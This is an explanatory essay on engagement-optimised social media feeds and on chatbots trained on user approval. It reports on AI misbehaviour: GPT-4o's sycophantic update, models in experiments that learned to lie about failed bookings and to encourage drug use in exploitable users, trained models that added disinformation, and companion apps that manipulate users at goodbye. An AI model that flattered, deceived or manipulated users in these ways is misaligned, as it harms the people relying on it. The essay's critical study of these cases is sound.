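As one of its emergency measures, Facebook gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for publishers, then reversed the change after the 2020 election. Outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. Without figures for visits or revenue, it is unclear whether Facebook reversed the change for commercial reasons or because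 it had always meant it to be temporary.

### Fewer notifications

Facebook's long notification test suggests that activity lost in a short test can come back. Narayanan reports that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A company that sends fewer should therefore expect to lose some activity at first and regain it later. In this case, short-term engagement was a poor guide to long-term engagement, and fewer interruptions served both users and Facebook. The finding is Facebook's own, and it concerns how often the app sends notifications, not how it orders posts.

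Instagram reported similar results after changing how it chose notifications. It used to choose them by the predicted chance of a click, which favors people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user opens Instagram on 90% of days with a notification and 88% without, while another opens it on 30% with and 10% without. The first user is more likely to click, but notifications raise their chance of opening the app by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second. Meta (2022) reports that when Instagram selected notifications by the difference they made, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

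Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that made notifications less repetitive. The system sent significantly fewer notifications, and people clicked a larger share of them. That share would also rise if Instagram only stopped sending the notifications people were least likely to click, so the increase doesn't rule out a fall in total activity. Both reports are Meta's own accounts of its engineering work.

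### What practitioners disclosed

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. The participants discussed signals other than users' clicks, comments and viewing time, such as scores for clickbait or trustworthiness, answers to surveys about individual posts, and "see less like this" buttons. Many of the claims come from unnamed platforms, so outsiders can't check them, but the paper also collects public evidence.

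That evidence includes two cases in which the effect of quality ranking changed direction over time. In one, Facebook ranked posts for a randomly chosen group of users without some of its quality terms, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. In the other, YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell at first, though Goodrow had reported that it eventually rose. The table compares these cases with Facebook's notification test.

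| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Posts viewed up by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sends more notifications | Engagement higher | Engagement lower over a year |

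Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. In all three cases, a company that relied on such a test would probably have made the wrong choice by its own standards. Companies also run longer comparisons, often over 6 to 12 months, but mainly to assess a team's work as a whole.

Participants generally believed that many quality measures improve long-term retention, and most platforms give them substantial weight. In a Lawfare article, people who have worked in or studied large platforms similarly dispute the idea that companies rank for engagement alone. They argue that a company that wants its platform to last must also care about users' experience.

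Critics object to more than low quality, though. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from "sensitive" content such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyperpartisan politics. Clickbait attracts people and then disappoints them, so demoting it tends to help retention. But people who look at sensitive content often want more, so demoting that often hurts retention. If this is right, a faulty proxy explains much of the clickbait in feeds, while divergence better explains hostile politics. The "bad for the world" test fits this account if many of the demoted posts were offensive rather than just misleading.

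This distinction is less firm than it sounds. Cunningham relies partly on his own experience, and the table that formalizes his argument puts the correlation between sensitivity and retention at zero, not above it. A company may also profit from removing posts that increase retention, because such posts can cause trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators. He estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's costs, although its effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less. A drop in visits is therefore good evidence of a cost to the company, but it does not measure everything that affects the company's interests.

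### Asking users about individual posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. These predictions can still improve ranking, because engagement predictions for individual posts are also poor.

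In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it predicted which posts people would dismiss or hide, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues write that several platforms had found at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, though the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. Pinterest has published an overview of its non-engagement signals. Social Media Today reports that the company illustrates the problem with ranking by engagement using the example of a car crash that people can't look away from.

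Showing people better posts may not make them noticeably happier. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" ranking, comparing users who had it with a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although Zuckerberg had promoted the change as a way to improve it. The workshop's participants agreed that ranking changes usually shift broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. Narrower aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, are easier to achieve.

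### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favors content that people approve of even though they usually disagree with each other. One simple version takes the lower of two groups' ratings:

bridging score = min(approval in group A, approval in group B)

One side's enthusiasm for a post therefore can't offset the other side's dislike. In the example below, which uses invented ratings from 1 to 5, the attack on Democrats ranks first by average rating but last by bridging score.

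| Post | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty attack on Democrats | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Explanation of a new tax rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Senators of both parties visit a flooded town | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3 |

X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, where users write corrections to other people's posts. The software favors notes that get approval from raters on both sides of whatever issue most divides them. Twitter's researchers found that such notes scored higher on helpfulness and correcting false information. Similarly, an internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying.

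What a bridging system promotes depends on which groups it considers. If two rival parties both despise a third group, a post attacking that group could score well with both. A bridging system that considered only Myanmar's Buddhist factions, for example, might have promoted posts against the Rohingya. A true but unwelcome report about one party could also score badly, because that party's supporters would reject it. Designers can include more groups or check accuracy separately, but they still have to choose which disagreements the system takes into account.

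### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the largest independent test of alternative rankings so far. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, selected three entries and added two of their own. They then used a browser extension to change what volunteers saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over about six months around the 2024 US election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, about 2,700 of whom kept the platforms' own ranking as a control group.

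| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that express qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
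| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties' supporters | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues equate this narrowing with two and a half years of the historical rise in polarization. But their full index also covers how comfortable people are with having friends from each party. If polarization grows by 0.021 SD a year, as Allcott and colleagues estimate, the effect on that index is closer to a year and a quarter of the rise.

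The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, so a single result just below the 5% threshold could easily be due to chance. The estimates for all five rankers point towards less polarization, which is reassuring, but they share a control group, and an unusual control group could have pushed all five in the same direction. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

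People's experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on an index of questions about topics such as meaningful connections and upsetting content. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, possibly in place of posts they valued. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience.

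Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between rankers. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

The study is also a weak test of bridging in the sense of agreement between opponents. Only the Diverse Approval ranker used that definition, and its ratings were a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would think of a post. The researchers did not systematically check those predictions against real people's opinions. Diverse Approval did not significantly reduce polarization, and it reduced time spent on X, so the paper's favorable conclusion about "bridging content" is based mainly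 on the other rankers.

### What the new rankers did to time spent

On average, the rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The Facebook result suggests a small conflict between the company's interests and less polarizing feeds. On X, most of the rankers appear to have served the company's interests better than its own system did, while also making feeds less polarizing. The extra time on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not maximizing time spent, either because the company had tuned it badly or because the company was pursuing another aim, such as its owner's politics. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Time spent on a desktop is also an imperfect guide to revenue.

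The loss of time on Facebook is small for each person but not for the company, since it would come to about 12 million hours a day if it held for two billion daily users. In 2018 Facebook accepted a larger loss, roughly 50 million hours a day, when it expected its new ranking to benefit the company later. A company may therefore accept a loss of this size if it expects a later gain, but the experiment gives Facebook little reason to expect one. The experiment ran long enough for users to adjust, and the researchers believe it captured lasting effects.

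The researchers expect the benefits would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write less hostile posts. That is plausible given what European parties told Facebook in 2019, but this experiment couldn't test it.

In a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, more diverse feeds exposed people to less toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026). The feeds had only modest effects on what people did there. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on a platform where more users disagree about politics.

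### Who decides what is good for users

A company that stops ranking by engagement has to rank by something else, and its staff may put their own values into the feed. Stray and colleagues concede in *What are you optimizing for?* that designers tend to fix the problems that they and their social circles notice. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, because someone at the company still decides how many likes a comment is worth. Yet many engineers regard engagement as a neutral measure of what people want and consider judgments of quality paternalistic, according to Cunningham.

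In surveys, users make the judgment, but the company chooses the question. People may answer "Does this post make you angry?" very differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Workshop participants acknowledged that a company can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. If so, the 2020 test measured users' values less directly than its name suggests. Companies could help by publishing the exact questions and the alternatives they rejected.

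Users' honest ratings can also be wrong. Cunningham writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", so a company needs fact-checkers or other outside evidence as well.

Users can manipulate some signals, for example by organizing to report a rival's posts. Platforms limit the influence of such reports or give less weight to users who have misused them. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the company chooses at random whom to ask, but the people who answer may still be unrepresentative. Publishers can also learn what scores well in a survey model, as they did with Facebook's 2018 ranking.

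Another approach is to let the people affected help set the objective. In one project that Stray and colleagues describe, a food charity's drivers, donors, recipients and staff built simple models of their own priorities. Each model's output then counted as a vote on how to match donations with recipients. Participants considered the new system fair, and it distributed food more equitably. This would be much harder for a global social network, since its users disagree about far more and many of the people it affects don't use it.

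### Choice, defaults and rules for every company

Letting people choose their own ranking avoids imposing one set of values on everyone. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to offer several recommender systems, including at least one that aims at long-term value to the user. But few people change their settings, so the default matters much more than the alternatives. Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users touched ranking controls other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. For minors, Moehring and colleagues would make a system that aims at long-term value the default, or a non-personalized one if the platform doesn't know enough to provide it.

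Choice also does little about externalities, because someone who enjoys election rumours has no reason to select a feed without them.

Competition can also discourage a platform from demoting hostile posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform would lose 2% of its visits if it acted alone, because some users would switch to a rival, but might lose only 0.5% if every platform did the same. A company willing to accept the smaller loss might still refuse to act first. A rule that binds all platforms would remove the disadvantage of acting first, though each would still have a reason to comply as cheaply as possible.

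A legislator could write such a rule without dictating which posts rank highest. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms disclose their ranking weights and the metrics they use to reward product teams. Platforms would also have to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old design for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and allow an independent audit. American courts might find this easier to accept than a ban on algorithmic ranking, because companies would still choose what to value. Several states have passed laws on social media algorithms, many of which then faced legal challenges.

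Twelve-month comparisons would show whether a safer feed makes a company permanently lose users or only appears to in a two-week test. They would still miss most network-wide effects and would need to track more than retention, because a company can keep its users while harming them or other people.

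## Chatbots tuned on user approval

The precedent could apply to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, because companies train chatbots partly on what people like, and people like some answers that are bad for them.

### How approval shapes a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior) and whether users like it.

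Developers have usually paid annotators to judge answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, write that companies are increasingly interested in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they cost nothing and reflect each user's tastes, and because satisfied users are good for business. But users often rate answers about their own plans or behaviour, while annotators usually judge strangers' conversations. The conversation also gives the model some information about the user, but normally none about the annotator.

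In simplified form:

reward = main signal + w × user approval

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan (the numbers are invented). A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval is multiplied by a weight w and added to the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall as long as w is below two-thirds. At w = 1, the flattering answer totals 1.4 and the candid one 1.3. People at the company choose the weight, as they do for a feed. But changing the weight in a feed only reorders posts, whereas training with a new weight changes the model itself, including how it answers in conversations where nobody presses a feedback button.

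Flattery may come from sources other than user feedback. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text a model was first trained on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

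The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company chose to follow the users' response over the testers' impressions.

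VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT then began to praise virtually any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

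OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a longer account that followed, it also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Did OpenAI get what it wanted?

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and pointed out that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. If he is right, the update resembles clickbait on early YouTube. OpenAI started undoing the change after four days, while Facebook took three years to stop giving angry reactions extra weight.

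*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), suggests that OpenAI was partly responsible for how its software behaved. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the share of users who returned daily and weekly had become the main measure of ChatGPT's success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's account of the launch, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

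The two accounts are fairly consistent. In its post, OpenAI describes the decision as based on users' approval, but it also lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. If return visits decided the matter, a short test of them favored the wrong model, as short tests of engagement have done for feeds.

In March, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The rollback restored a model that was less flattering but probably still not candid. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases justify alarm, but they can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis and how often people already in crisis turned to it.

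OpenAI later made the chatbot safer, which came with "a tradeoff: less usage", according to a Times passage quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. Accepting that loss means OpenAI wasn't simply maximizing use, but by then it also faced lawsuits and terrible publicity, so safety may have been the more profitable choice. The flattery was probably a failure that OpenAI did not want. The decision to launch is better evidence for the full-stack argument, because OpenAI had a warning and gave more weight to the growth figures.

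### Training models on feedback that can be exploited

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on user approval. Two of them, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier modelled recommender systems that change their users' preferences. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it on the conversations that had received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

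Users in the experiment asked for one of four things: support with a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, advice on whether to try something harmful, views on politics, or help with a booking. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the support task, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

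At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made only some users in the support task exploitable and had the rest react sensibly. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them.

Training on user approval favors a model that gives bad advice only to the users who reward it. Suppose that 98 of 100 users reward good advice with +1 and bad advice with −1, while the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice scores 96 points, and giving everyone bad advice scores −96. A model that gives each user what that user rewards scores 100. An A/B test would show this as a slight improvement in satisfaction over giving everyone good advice.

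Standard tests could not reliably detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when 2% of users were exploitable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores more than the behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. But in the booking task, the model stopped telling an obvious lie and began, more subtly, to talk users out of travelling.

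The largest gap in this evidence is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the rule that made some simulated users exploitable, so the experiment shows how training responds to such users but not how many exist or how badly they would be misled. Williams and colleagues reply that a tiny minority of exploitable users is enough to produce the effect, and that a separate study with human annotators found milder effects of the same kind. They also tried training on longer conversations of up to ten steps, because theory suggests that manipulation grows when a system plans further ahead. Training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful, so that prediction remains untested.

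### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience rather than to satisfy a user. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared pairs of messages and chose one from each. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning message. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the resulting messages for problems such as claims that did not match the product description.

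The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training on the audience's choices and comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
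| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a model trained on sales began describing a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

El and Zou's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic, because it reports relative increases. "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is serious, but the "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is the rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about three extra pitches in a thousand, and chance could easily produce it in a test on 1,024 products. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models. It sets a 4.9% gain in votes beside 22.3% more disinformation, but Llama made the gain and Qwen the increase. (Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the conclusion survives.)

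The link between winning and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but barely sold more, and Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou confirmed one of the gains with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That supports the claim that such training helps sell products, but it does not show that people preferred the false descriptions in particular.

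### What flattery does to people

The best evidence with real users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 widely used models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people who answered the same kinds of questions did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned, any independent judge would look lenient by comparison, but they report that the result holds up against other human judgments.

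Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the consequences. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite.

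People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the experiments with imaginary quarrels, participants wrote a letter to the other person. 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

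In one experiment, participants who believed that advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter. Yet participants called the flattering version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

A company that removed flattery would probably see a smaller effect than this comparison suggests. The experiments compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user, not one that weighed both sides, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that readers often took neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The wish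 to return was also only an intention that participants stated after one conversation.

Even so, the same answers in these experiments left people less willing to make peace and made them want to come back. The research on feeds mostly could not show both effects together. The harm to the other person in the quarrel, who might have received an apology, is an externality because that person cannot rate the answers.

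### Companions and dependence

Some apps sell conversation with characters that act as friends or partners, so the companies that run them have much the same interest in long sessions as social networks do. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulation when a user said goodbye. Their characters made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement, but they worked against what the user had just said they wanted.

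Evidence on whether the apps create dependence is mixed. In a 21-day experiment described in the same paper, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the study assigned people to use a companion, and may have included few who would seek one out.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a popular companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But people may also turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already failing. Nearly two thirds of the users did not answer the second survey, and statistical corrections for such losses depend on assumptions that nobody can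 fully check.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized experiments in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Participants generally found the relationship-seeking versions more appealing at first, though the most extreme settings could put them off. With repeated exposure, participants found these versions less appealing and liked the versions that avoided a relationship more. A developer who compared the versions for a day or two would therefore probably launch the one that people later enjoyed less, as Facebook would have done with its extra notifications. If people keep using a companion after they stop enjoying it, they resemble the users in the two-selves model.

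### How assistants earn money

OpenAI was slow to adopt advertising, the business model of the feeds. In May 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said advertising would be a last resort. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* traces what followed. By December the company had annualized revenue of about $4 billion but expected to burn $5 billion a year. Internal forecasts leaked the following April projected revenue from free users of $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion in 2029. In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had launched advertising in Facebook's News Feed, to run its applications.

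OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to insider.gr's *OpenAI*. By 21 October OpenAI had extended them to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought campaigns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). The August rate is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Facebook earned far more than that per user in 2017, so OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more from its users' attention.

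Ads appear only to people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, who make up the great majority of users. OpenAI also sells more expensive subscriptions, services for businesses, and access to its models for other companies' software. Each source of income rewards different behaviour. In simplified form:

gain from one more conversation = ad revenue + change in expected future payments − computing cost

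Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation costs one cent to run and its ads bring in two cents. OpenAI then profits from every extra conversation with a free user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and has 300 extra conversations costs the company $3 and brings in no ads. Counting only the next month's fee, OpenAI recovers that $3 if the extra use makes the subscriber at least 15 percentage points more likely to renew. With subscriptions, the company therefore gains from a habit strong enough to keep people paying, but not from endless use. Companies that pay for software engineering or customer service want the work done, and they can measure whether it was.

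OpenAI says that it labels ads clearly, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers cannot read private conversations. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, it is also introducing controls to keep ads away from users in a vulnerable state. If OpenAI keeps these promises, no advertiser can buy a favorable answer. But the promises do not cover how the company trains the model. Facebook's ranking served advertising by keeping people on the site, even though advertisers did not choose which friends' posts ranked first. A chatbot could serve advertising in the same way without mentioning any product.

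The pressure may grow as advertising becomes easier to measure. In March, advertisers complained that they could not tell whether ChatGPT ads worked, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI to invite more advertisers, expand ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI has since connected its system to outside firms that trace purchases back to ads.

Advertising in chatbots is not inevitable, however. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, mocked the plan to put ads in chatbots in its first Super Bowl campaign, evidently expecting to win customers. The campaign shows how Anthropic wants to be known, but it isn't evidence of what the company trains its models to do.

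### Will assistants repeat the pattern?

One reason to expect chatbots to repeat the pattern of engagement-ranked feeds is that companies can already measure approval and return visits, and OpenAI once gave those numbers more weight than its staff's doubts. Users prefer answers that make them behave worse towards other people, so a developer that makes its chatbot more candid risks losing them to a rival. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will correct the problem. A chatbot can also tailor its output to please a user more closely than a feed can. A feed can show a jealous husband only posts that somebody has written, while a chatbot can write a justification for him personally, using what he told it last month.

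A sceptic can answer that people use assistants for a purpose they state. Someone who asks for a working program or a correct tax form will notice when it fails, even if the assistant flatters them. Many customers pay, so the company can earn money without holding their attention. Users can also put the same question to two assistants and compare the answers, which is hard to do with two feeds. And a student who leaves ChatGPT for another chatbot doesn't lose touch with friends who stay.

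These are good reasons to expect less divergence in work that the user can check, but they are weaker for personal advice. A person who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister has stated a goal, but has no way to test the answer. Comparing assistants helps only if they differ, and Cheng and colleagues found excessive approval across models from many companies. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations may also become harder to leave. Most of ChatGPT's users don't pay for it, so the group with the weakest protection is also the largest. The precedent seems most likely to apply to companion chatbots and free, ad-funded advice, and least likely to apply to coding tools for businesses.

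Feeds are a weaker precedent for assistants that act for people, because one risk is smaller and another is larger. An assistant that spends an hour arranging a trip holds nobody's attention, so the incentive to keep people scrolling largely disappears. But the user then judges the assistant by its report rather than its actions, as in the booking experiment. A traveller will discover a false claim about a booking on arrival at the hotel, but will probably never find out that the assistant chose, from ten hotels that were good enough, the one that paid for the introduction. OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September.
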